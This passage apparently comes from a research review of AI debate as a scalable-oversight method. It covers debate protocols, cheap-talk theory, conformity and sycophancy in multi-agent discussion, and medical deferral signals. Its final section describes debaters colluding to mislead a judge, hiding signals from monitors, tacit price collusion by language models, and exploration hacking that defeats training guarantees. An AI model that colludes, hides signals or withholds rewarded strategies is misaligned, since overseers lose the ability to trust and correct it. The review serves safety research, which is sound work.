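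However, F2 makes these differences hard to interpret. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a program that flagged every response would have *P* = 0.62 and *R* = 1, for a score of about 89, which is higher than any in the table. A gain of two points could therefore mean that a system flagged more responses without getting better at telling good ones from bad. On F1, which weights *P* and *R* equally, flagging everything would score about 77, and collaborative debate scored between 74 and 78 in single runs with six pairs of models.

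The low scores for competitive debate are more informative because they show that judges often believed a debater who said that a faulty response was fine. With GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as debaters, competitive debate scored 24.9 in a single run, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2. An overseer looking for errors would have done much better without the debaters' arguments. In the transcripts, Chen and colleagues found competitive debaters misstating the task's requirements and making overconfident claims.

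### Debating only the disagreements

Collaborative debate scores higher than competitive debate partly because it skips the debate when the models' first answers match. Across the pairs, the models disagreed on roughly 25% to 40% of responses. Competitive debate also ran on the rest, where one debater had to attack an answer that both models had given. When Chen and colleagues added the skipping rule to competitive debate, its scores rose, but they were still lower than collaborative debate's for every pair, even when collaborative debate ran without the rule.

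Skipping debate when two models already agree saves money, but then nobody looks for errors that both have missed. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem when critics agreed with a proposer's wrong solution. Skipping debate makes most sense for models that tend to make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues estimated that if a judge always picked the right model when two disagreed, errors would fall by 18% to 77% compared with the better model alone, depending on the models and the task. Collaborative debate achieved only part of this reduction.

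Collaboration helps less when the debaters are copies of one model. With GPT-4o-mini as both debaters and the judge, collaborative debate scored 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. With a weaker model, Mistral-7B, as the judge, it scored 74.4. This is the paper's closest test to scalable oversight, because the judge was weaker than both debaters. Collaboration still did far better than competition, which scored 53.2, but an overseer would have done better to use one debater's unaided answer.

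It is also unclear how much the detailed instructions matter. For one pairing of GPT-4o-mini and Llama, removing the quotation checks, confidence statements and self-criticism together lowered the average score only from 86.2 to 85.6. Most of the advantage over competitive debate seems to come from asking debaters to fill gaps in each other's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also had an independent rater assess claims in debates where the models had started with different answers. Collaborative debaters had the highest share of claims that the evidence supported, and competitive debaters had the highest share that it contradicted. Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other, and the answer they settled on had little to do with which one was correct. A strong model sometimes gave up a correct answer to agree with a weaker one.

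Results were mixed on two other kinds of task, with smaller models. Collaborative debate cut the success rate of harmful requests to 0.3% or less, while consensus-seeking debate left it above 20%. With the largest budget, collaborative debate solved six of 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with four for the better single model, but it solved only three with smaller budgets.

### Talk that the judge can't check

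Chen and colleagues explain the failure of competitive debate with a theory of cheap talk, meaning communication that doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff and that the listener can't verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and because the two want slightly different decisions, the adviser gives only a rough idea of the truth.

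*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), gives an example in which the truth is a number between 0 and 1 and the adviser wants the decision-maker to choose a number 0.1 above it. If the adviser reported exact numbers, they would exaggerate and the decision-maker would stop believing the reports. In a single message, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. More precise reports become credible as the two parties' interests move closer together.

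Every game of this kind also has an uninformative equilibrium, which economists call babbling. The adviser's messages have nothing to do with the truth, so the decision-maker ignores them. Because the decision-maker ignores them, the adviser gains nothing by making them informative. Wolitzky notes that this equilibrium exists in any cheap-talk game, including games where both parties want exactly the same thing.

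Chen and colleagues use *R*₀ for the error rate of an ideal judge who sees only the debaters' initial answers and reasoning. They state three propositions:

- **Competitive debate:** at the worst equilibrium for the judge, the error rate is *R*₀, so the debate hasn't helped.
- **Consensus-seeking debate:** an ideal judge who sees only the points the debaters agree on can't do better than one who sees the whole exchange. It does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed its verdict.
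- **Collaborative debate:** at the best equilibrium, the error rate is at most *R*₀, and is lower if the debaters add information about the truth.

From these they derive a ranking of error rates:

collaborative ≤ consensus-seeking ≤ *R*₀ = competitive

The ranking depends on judging competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. Suppose an overseer rewarded both debaters whenever the judge was right, which is about as cooperative as a practical reward can be. Babbling would still be an equilibrium, because neither debater could help a judge who ignored them both. This cooperative debate would also have an error rate of *R*₀ at its worst equilibrium.

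Economists usually compare equilibria of the same kind. According to Wolitzky, Sobel and Crawford argued informally for focusing on the most informative equilibrium, and later work gave some support for that choice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose interests differ from the user's, also uses this equilibrium as its standard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result about competition covers only the worst case and is compatible with experiments in which debate helped.

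Competition would still fail in this model if we compared the best equilibria. Suppose the judge can check nothing, and both debaters know whether the sorting program works. Alice wants the judge to choose her answer whether or not it is right, Bob wants the judge to reject it, and both can say anything. They play the same zero-sum game in either case, so at equilibrium Alice wins equally often whether she is right or wrong, and an observer can't learn anything about the program from the verdict.

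If debates were cheap talk, they would never help a judge when the debaters were fully informed and played perfectly. Yet Khan and colleagues' judges improved a great deal after reading debates. Those judges had verified quotations from the story, and the model leaves out evidence that judges can check.

### Talk that the judge can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, describes cheap talk as one extreme of a range. The other extreme consists of models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. Competition seems to help the listener much more in these models. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and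 strategic sophistication. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, someone wants it known.

Debaters on opposing sides have a reason to expose each other's errors. Suppose Alice argues that a program works and Bob argues that it loses repeated values. If Bob is right, he can show the judge a list that comes back one item short. If he is wrong, Alice can point to the line that keeps the repeated values. But if both are rewarded for agreeing, and both have already said that the program works, neither has a reason to mention a list on which it fails.

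Real debates fall between the two extremes. A judge can check a quotation or run a short program, but a weak judge can't check a derivation in graduate-level physics. Competition should therefore do best when decisive evidence is easy to verify, and lose its advantage when that evidence is hard to verify. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this, since their judges couldn't check the science and did no better than chance after a debate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because their debaters also had no training in debate.

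In theory, even a reward for agreement can bring out the truth. Wolitzky describes a decision-maker who threatens to choose an option that both of two advisers dislike whenever their reports differ. An adviser who expects the other to be honest then does best by being honest too. Wolitzky adds that such equilibria don't seem very robust. Debaters who cared only about agreeing would also be just as willing to agree on something false.

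### The reward for seeking the truth

In Chen and colleagues' theory, collaborative debate avoids babbling because they define the reward so that a debater earns more by adding information about the right answer, whether or not the judge uses it. A debater with something to contribute therefore always gains by contributing it. The theory assumes this incentive, but a designer of debates would have to create it.

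The reward doesn't require debaters to be truthful either. A debater that always says the opposite of the truth gives as much information, in the mathematical sense, as one that always tells the truth. An ideal judge who knew it did this could reverse everything it said, but a real judge would be misled. To assign the reward, an overseer would also have to know the right answer, which debate is supposed to help find.

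Chen and colleagues prompted models to collaborate and left training them on this reward to future work. Their results therefore show how those models respond to a request to collaborate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, trained a critic on a zero-sum reward. By the end of training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even though the prompt told it to confirm correct ones. A collaborative prompt might likewise lose its effect if training rewarded something else, such as persuading the judge.

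The claim that added information always lowers the error rate is also too strong. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and a debater's message is equally likely to move it to 85% or 95%. The message carries information, but the judge gives the same verdict either way and is still wrong 10% of the time. Ranking collaborative debate above consensus-seeking debate also assumes that debaters send the same messages in both, except that some are missing from the consensus version, but debaters with different aims would presumably say different things.

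The theory also can't explain the largest effect in the experiments, which is that competitive debate often did much worse than a single model. An ideal judge can always ignore a debate, so competition could never push the judge's error rate above *R*₀. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to real judges believing misleading arguments, which seems right, but their propositions assume an ideal judge. The evidence that collaboration protects a judge from being misled comes more from the experiments than from the theory.

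### Persuasion or inquiry

Chen and colleagues compare competitive debate to Walton and Krabbe's persuasion dialogue, and the aims of collaborative debate to those of an inquiry. The comparison fits the debaters' goals but not the rules they follow. A competitive debater can't concede to a good argument, so competitive debate is closer to a quarrel than to a persuasion dialogue.

Collaborative debate shares the aim of an inquiry, but it is closer to persuasion as Walton describes it, because each debater still has an answer to defend and has to acknowledge the other side's good points. Disagreement Resolution is even closer to persuasion, since it begins with two conflicting views and normally ends when one party adopts the other's.

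The kind of dialogue the models are having affects when they should stop. Persuasion has achieved its goal once the parties share a view, but an inquiry in Black and Hunter's system continues until neither party has anything to add. Disagreement Resolution stops as soon as two answers match, even if the model that just switched had the better argument.

The protocol could borrow the stricter rule, so that after Bob accepted that the second pile keeps equal items, he and Alice would have to keep looking together for inputs that break the program, perhaps an empty list or a list of identical values, and show the judge what they had tried. A model that had wrongly given up its answer could then return to it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether such extra rounds would undo more wrong agreements than right ones.

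## Why models agree and what their agreement shows

If Bob drops his objection and adopts Alice's answer, a judge who can't read code has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Bob may have reread the second line of the sorting program and seen that it keeps equal items. He may have conformed, adopting Alice's answer only because she stated it. His instructions may have told him to look for agreement. Or he and Alice may have misread the task in the same way, in which case they would have agreed without any discussion. The transcript could look much the same in each case.

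Most of the evidence on this comes from a simpler setup than the debates described so far. Several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again, often for two or three rounds. The group's answer is the one most of them give at the end. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but it is closer to a discussion, because the models have no sides to defend and there is usually no judge.

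### What makes a model switch

Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks them to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the influence of other models. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: knowing nothing about the others, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

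The copies changed 37% of their answers even when they knew nothing about the others. In the cases where a copy kept its answer, it switched to another copy's answer 29.3% of the time when it saw the answers alone. Hao and colleagues count only these switches as conformity. In another 487 cases, a copy switched only when it could read the reasoning.

| What the copy saw before switching | Switches | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
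|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Conformity did slightly more good than harm here. This is plausible, because a copy that disagrees with four others has some reason to suspect that it made a mistake. The last row is more worrying for anyone who hopes that arguments will lead models to the truth. Copies that gave in only after reading the reasoning were a little more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one.

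GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how many other copies of the model appeared to support the correct answer. When Hao and colleagues varied this number among the four other copies, GPT-4o answered correctly 14.0% of the time with one supporting copy, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

They also tested how models respond to a single peer with a wrong answer, presented in four ways. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give way, so the percentages are higher than they would be in an ordinary discussion.

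| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Empty reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to give way and DeepSeek less likely. All three models gave way most often to the plausible argument. So even if Alice's argument did persuade Bob, it may have been a bad one.

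Bob's own explanation of why he changed his mind may not help much either, because he may have settled on the new answer before he began to write his reasons for it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of a small open model and made copies answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among copies that went on to change their answers, between 49% and 65% already gave the new answer at that point, depending on the model. When copies reconsidered alone, the range was 13% to 35%.

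The other copies' reasoning still had an effect, and for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, it had about twice as much influence as their bare answers. Batra and colleagues also found that describing a peer as having a good track record influenced all three models more than describing it as a professor.

A model that gives in may also still hold some of the information behind its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied four models after they had yielded to a unanimous majority. In all four, they could still detect the intermediate fact behind the original answer in the model's internal activity. This doesn't prove that the models privately disagreed, because a model can work out the fact again from the question, and the models also represented the fact behind the majority's answer. Strengthening the original fact's signal restored first answers in only two of the four models.

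### Right answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and rose in six on school mathematics. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but some aren't. For example, the group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, below the 34% that a single Mistral scored alone.

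Models that switched answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would receive a reward for each correct answer, but this didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong and in many cases increased them. The reward existed only in the prompt, so this doesn't show what training on a real reward would do.

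*The Cost of Consensus* compares discussion among ten copies of one small model with two controls. Each copy revised its answer alone in the first control and read reasoning about unrelated problems in the second. With Qwen2.5-7B on difficult arithmetic problems, an average of 83.5% of the copies gave the same answer after discussion, compared with 73.0% after working alone. But the group was right less often after discussion (58.8%) than after working alone (61.0%) or reading about unrelated problems (63.2%). The unrelated reasoning may have contained some useful arithmetic, but reasoning about the actual problem should have helped more.

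A Ministral model did much worse. Copies with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others, and the group's accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 48.3% when the copies worked alone. At least one copy had the right answer on 53% of the problems.

However, a count of lost answers leaves out the wrong answers that discussion corrects. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded changes in both directions across 6,925 discussions, each between three copies of one model. In 253 of them, a correct majority became a wrong one. For 6,525 of the discussions, they calculated that keeping the group's first vote would have prevented 251 losses but also 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

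Final accuracy can hide this turnover. On 200 questions, three copies of GLM-4.6 lost six correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones, so their accuracy fell by only one question, from 76.0% to 75.5%. Models that reason at length before answering also showed both kinds of change in all eleven settings that Li and colleagues tried. In those settings, copies that revised alone ended with fewer correct answers than copies that discussed, but they also produced more ties, and much of the difference may come from how ties are counted.

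Discussion therefore helps some groups and harms others, depending on the models and the questions.

### Telling models how much to agree

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) varied how often debaters were told to agree. They added the sentence "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the prompt, and ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5. The system that was most affected by this instruction had an "angel" debater that answered first, a "devil" debater originally told to contradict it, and a judge that decided between them.

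On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, asking the devil to agree more improved accuracy by about 15%. With the agreement setting at 90%, the system went from worst to best of those tested on a larger set of medical questions. But strong disagreement worked better on 50 arithmetic problems designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong.

The likely reason is that the angel's first answer was usually right on the medical questions and often wrong on the arithmetic ones. Choosing a value for X therefore amounts to guessing how often the first speaker is right. Someone who already has the answers to similar questions can tune X, but an overseer facing unfamiliar questions can't. Changing X also had little effect on another discussion system, and the best value for GPT-3.5 worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral, a model from another company.

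In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts to vary the attitudes of both debaters. The prompts range from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even when that makes it less accurate. The peacemaker's attitude is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily, which researchers have mostly studied in conversations with users.

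Pairs of highly sycophantic debaters generally did worst. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 82.0% on common-sense questions when both were peacemakers and 83.9% with the best combination. When Qwen debated Llama-3.3-70B on the same questions, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and two troublemakers did best. On MMLU-Pro the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points. Many of the best combinations paired a more agreeable debater with a more independent one, which Yao and colleagues recommend. But they tried at least 45 combinations for each pair of models, so some of the winners probably scored highest by chance.

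GPT-5-mini also rated how far each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. The ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned right answers. This correlation comes partly from the rating method, because GPT-5-mini was told to look for debaters that changed their answers to match the others.

Telling models to be independent has the opposite drawback. Hao and colleagues chose the copies of GPT-4o most likely to switch answers and gave them a prompt that encouraged independence. These copies adopted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and the effect on accuracy was too small to detect. A prompt can change how readily a model switches, but it can't help the model judge when it should.

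### What agreement is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and Alice and Bob are each right 80% of the time. If they work independently, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

of the time. If Bob simply copies Alice, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so his agreement adds nothing to her answer.

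Real cases fall somewhere in between. In the table below, each debater's initial answers are right 80% of the time, not counting any that Bob copies.

| How they come to agree | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Both work independently | 68% | 94% |
| Bob copies Alice on half the questions | 84% | 86% |
| Bob copies Alice on every question | 100% | 80% |
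| Both work independently, but one question in ten misleads them both | 82% | 86% |
| Whoever is wrong gives way whenever the other is right | 100% | 96% |

The fourth row shows the effect of a shared error. Neither debater copies the other, but their agreement is no more reliable than if Bob had copied Alice half the time. The last row shows what one would hope for from a discussion, with agreement more reliable than when the two work independently. But a judge who sees only that Alice and Bob always agree can't tell this case from the one where Bob always copies Alice.

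Batra and colleagues measured where real models fall in this range. They treated each of three copies as a voter and calculated how many independent voters would be equally good at correcting errors:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. If ρ is 0, the group is worth three independent voters. If ρ is 1, the copies are always right or wrong together, so the group is worth one.

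On questions where the copies initially disagreed, groups that discussed for twelve rounds ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9. Groups whose copies reconsidered alone for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. By the end, between 94% and 99% of the groups that discussed were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose copies reconsidered alone.

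Discussion mostly turned majorities into unanimous groups. When the copies split two to one at first and were unanimous three rounds later, they chose the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than when copies reconsidered alone. For two of the models, accuracy after discussion was about one percentage point higher than that of the first majority vote. The third model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

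### Medical consultations

A medical question-answering system should pass its least reliable answers to a clinician, and disagreement among several models is an obvious warning sign. In November 2026, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested whether the warning still works after the models have consulted each other. Their procedure had five steps:

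1. A model names three kinds of specialist relevant to the question.
2. Three agents, each playing one of the specialists, separately analyse the question and vote.
3. A coordinator summarises the three analyses in a short report.
4. Each agent reads the report and votes again.
5. The system reads the three revised positions and chooses a final answer.

They ran this on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 medical questions in Vietnamese. In the main experiment, all three agents were copies of the same model, either Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B.

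The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measured how well agreement identified wrong answers. It is the percentage chance that the agents agreed less on a randomly chosen question the system answered wrongly than on a randomly chosen one it answered correctly, counting a tie as half. A signal no better than chance scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100.

The table gives the range across the three models.

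| | US exam, before | US exam, after | Vietnamese, before | Vietnamese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with unanimous votes | 56–90% | 84–97% | 41–79% | 65–95% |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 80–94% | 71–92% | 64–80% | 54–73% |
| Questions with unanimous wrong votes | 5–11% | 8–24% | 15–19% | 26–30% |
| AUROC of agreement | 67–69 | 54–57 | 62–65 | 54–56 |

Across both exams, the AUROC fell from between 62 and 69 to between 54 and 57, which is close to useless. The figures for Qwen on the US exam show why. After consulting, the agents were almost as likely to be unanimous when they were wrong as when they were right. Before consulting, they were unanimous on about 87% of the questions their majority got right and 52% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, they were unanimous on about 98% of the questions the system got right and 90% of those it got wrong.

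The agents' first votes help show how reliable a unanimous final answer is. On US exam questions where all three agents agreed at the end, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, if they had also agreed at the start. If they had started with a two-to-one split, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time. Someone who saw only the final votes could not have told these two groups apart.

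Agents in the minority conceded too readily. When one agent had the right answer and the other two shared a wrong one, the dissenter switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. Dissenters with a wrong answer switched to the majority's answer in 63% to 78% of cases, so being right made an agent only slightly more likely to keep its answer.

Agreement would have remained informative, despite being so common, if the agents had changed their minds for good reasons. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by simulating the second votes on questions with a two-to-one split. When dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was 54 to 57, about the same as the observed value. When only wrong dissenters switched, with nearly the same number of unanimous votes, it was 61 to 68.

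Two changes to the procedure didn't solve the problem. On the Vietnamese questions, the AUROC still fell from 63 to 55 when agents read each other's full analyses instead of the report. Three different models were unanimous in their first votes less often than three copies of Qwen (39.6% against 72.3%), but their unanimous votes were more accurate (86.3% against 79.8%). After consultation, unanimous votes from the copies were almost as accurate as those from the different models (72.7% against 73.5%).

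Consultation didn't make up for this with better answers, as final accuracy was within 1.2 points of the first majority vote for every model and exam. On the US exam, taking the most common of five separate answers from one model was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than consulting, and cost less.

The study used multiple-choice questions and models of moderate size, with a single round of consultation. Real cases don't come with four options, and a model given more time to reason might keep a right answer more often. But the main finding is consistent across three models and two languages.

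### Recording answers before the exchange

The practical lesson is to record each model's answer before it sees any other answers, and to show the judge this record along with the final answer. The Delphi method for consulting human experts likewise collects each expert's opinion before giving any feedback.

Using the first votes takes almost no extra work, since most discussion protocols already collect separate answers at the start and then ignore them. Suppose a system using Qwen answered the 80% of US exam questions with the most agreement and passed the rest to a clinician. It would get 10.2% of its answers wrong if it ranked questions by agreement in the first votes, and 15.5% if it used the final votes. If it answered every question, it would get 16.7% wrong. Checking only whether any agent had changed its vote worked nearly as well as using the first votes.

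An overseer who records the first answers can still let the discussion determine the group's final answer, and use the first answers to decide how far to trust it. Keeping the first answers as final would have lost the 804 corrections in Li and colleagues' discussions.

The first votes can also show when discussion is worth having. Nguyen and colleagues found that accepting the first answer when all three agents agreed, and consulting only when they didn't, gave accuracy within 0.4 points of consulting every time. It also cut model calls from nine per question to between 4.5 and 7.

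In the sorting dispute, Bob would give his own verdict on the program before seeing Alice's defence. If he later changed his verdict, the judge could ask which line changed his mind and check that line.

The same idea could help with the critics that Elasky and colleagues studied, which usually adopted the proposer's approach when they wrongly agreed with a solution. A critic could describe how it would solve the problem before seeing the proposer's attempt. This would record any different reading of the instructions before the proposer's solution could influence the critic.

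A record of first answers can't reveal an error that both models make from the start, such as misreading the sorting task in the same way. Using different models helps, as the medical results show, but models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. On the Vietnamese questions, about one in seven unanimous votes was wrong even in the most favourable condition, when three different models had agreed before any discussion. Only a check that doesn't depend on the models' opinions, such as running the program on 3, 1, 3 and comparing the output with the instructions, would catch an error the models share.

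### From discussion groups to debate

These results apply most directly to Disagreement Resolution and other protocols that let a debater adopt the opponent's answer. They don't apply to debates with fixed sides, where debaters can't switch answers. Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution only on questions where the two models started with different answers, so every agreement they recorded came from at least one switch. Those agreements resemble the split votes in the medical study more than the votes that were unanimous from the start.

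Adding a judge improved accuracy only modestly when Yao and colleagues compared discussions with and without one on MMLU-Pro. With two debaters, a judge raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.5 points, but some of that may have come from breaking ties, since two models that disagree have no majority. With three debaters, the gain was only 0.7 to 1.9 points. The judge was one of the models that debated, so it was about as capable as the debaters it supervised. Weaker judges may help even less, given that GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly every answer that the models in Jiang and colleagues' study agreed on.

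The difference in rewards is bigger. A model in a discussion group loses nothing by giving in, so its agreement is weak evidence. Under a zero-sum reward, conceding guarantees a loss, and debaters also tend to be overconfident about winning. If Bob concedes anyway, his concession should be better evidence than a switched vote in one of these groups, although trained debaters may concede too rarely for this to help much.

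Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters or older commercial models such as GPT-4o, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be harder to sway. When a peer gave a wrong answer without any argument, GPT-4o adopted it more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. An overseer could measure the rate for the actual debaters by asking them questions with known answers, showing each debater a wrong answer from its opponent, and counting how often it gives up a right one. Repeating the test with right answers from the opponent would show how often the debater corrects a wrong one. If it switches equally often in both tests, it is following its opponent regardless of which answer is right.

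## Collusion and the safeguards against it

Debaters collude when they mislead the judge because it benefits them both. A debater that gives up a right answer too easily also misleads the judge, but by accident. Suppose Alice and Bob have each run 3, 1, 3 through the sorting program and seen one of the 3s disappear. If the overseer rewards them for agreeing, they may both report that the program is correct.

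The judge could read the same report in four different situations:

| Why both say the program is correct | What Bob knows | What Bob would do if exposing a flaw paid more |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | The program works | Search and find nothing |
| Shared error | He misread the task, as Alice did | Search and probably find nothing |
| Conformity | He had doubts, but took Alice's word | Perhaps still take her word |
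| Collusion | The program loses repeated values | Show the judge the missing 3 |

Based on the last column, an overseer could vary the reward for agreeing on questions with known answers and count the false agreements. If false agreements become more common as the reward rises, the reward is causing some of them.

Agents can collude without planning to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss their strategy, from tacit collusion, in which they settle on one just by observing each other's actions. Agents can also hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their actions. Open discussion is the easiest for a monitor to catch, but training agents against the monitor would encourage them to collude in less visible ways. Tacit collusion can still be expensive. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms,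 margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36%, although the algorithms had no way to communicate.

### Why zero-sum scoring should prevent collusion

The usual argument that debaters won't collude has three premises:

- Each debater values only its reward from the current debate.
- Whatever one debater gains, the other loses.
- Training brings the debaters to an equilibrium.

Suppose the program is broken, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. If Bob stays quiet, the judge will side with Alice 90% of the time. If he shows the judge the missing 3, Alice will win only 20% of the time. Speaking up therefore raises Bob's expected reward from 0.1 to 0.8, so his silence can't be an equilibrium. Alice would like him to stay quiet, but their rewards add up to 1 either way, so no arrangement can leave both of them better off.

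They could take turns over many debates, with Bob keeping quiet in one and Alice in the next. Each would then win about half the time, as evenly matched debaters would anyway. Because the pact wouldn't change their average win rate, even a small benefit from outside the debates could make it worthwhile.

### Debaters with other aims

Holland and colleagues write a debater's overall aim as

*U* = Φ + λΨ

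where Φ is its reward for the debate, Ψ measures how well the exchange serves some other aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. They were interested in a single debater that wins honestly while pursuing something else. But if Alice and Bob share the other aim, their combined payoff is 1 + 2λΨ, which is no longer fixed. Silence costs Bob 0.7 in the example above, so he will stay quiet if it advances the other aim by more than 0.7 in the same units. An overseer who looked only at the rewards would still see a zero-sum game.

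The closest experimental test is a run in which Kenton and colleagues prompted both players to mislead a weakened judge. Bob's prompt told him to vouch for Alice's wrong answers, in effect an instruction to collude. Early in training, Bob often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly faulty mathematics, and Alice sometimes revealed her instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." By the end, Alice was solving problems correctly and Bob was inventing errors in her work.

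The zero-sum reward therefore ended this arrangement, at least on Alice's side. Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, because they only prompted the models to mislead. An aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.

### When both debaters expect to gain

Opposed rewards don't always produce opposed preferences, because debaters can misjudge their chances. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect to win 50% of clear exchanges and 60% of confusing ones. Both will prefer confusion, although it can't help them both. Real debaters may be this overconfident, since both sides often expected to win in the debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran.

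If the rewards do allow a joint gain, some models find it without communicating. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers, each run by a language model, set prices for 200 rounds. Lee prompted them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and nothing for GPT, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level. These were each company's cheapest models, with reasoning off or at a minimum.

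If the others held the monopoly price, a seller that cut its own price to 1.50 would have raised its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. But the sellers could see the last 20 rounds, so they could respond to a price cut. Debaters with a zero-sum reward and no memory of earlier debates are in a very different position. The experiment is a better guide to what might happen if an overseer rewarded debaters for agreeing.

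### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It makes four main claims:

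1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Collusion casts doubt on the claim that training has reached equilibrium. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model tries and is rewarded for. If Bob never mentions the missing 3, he never earns the reward for mentioning it, so training can't reinforce that behavior. Buhl and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. The debaters may then appear to have reached equilibrium because small changes in behavior bring no improvement, even though Bob could gain a great deal by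 mentioning the missing 3.

The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One suggestion is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If Bob's reward rises sharply against a frozen Alice, he was probably missing or withholding good objections. But if he was withholding them deliberately, he might keep doing so during the extra training. Another suggestion is to let a trusted model make many attempts and see how much reward the best attempt earns. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get reliable guarantees, and call this "a major gap" in their argument.

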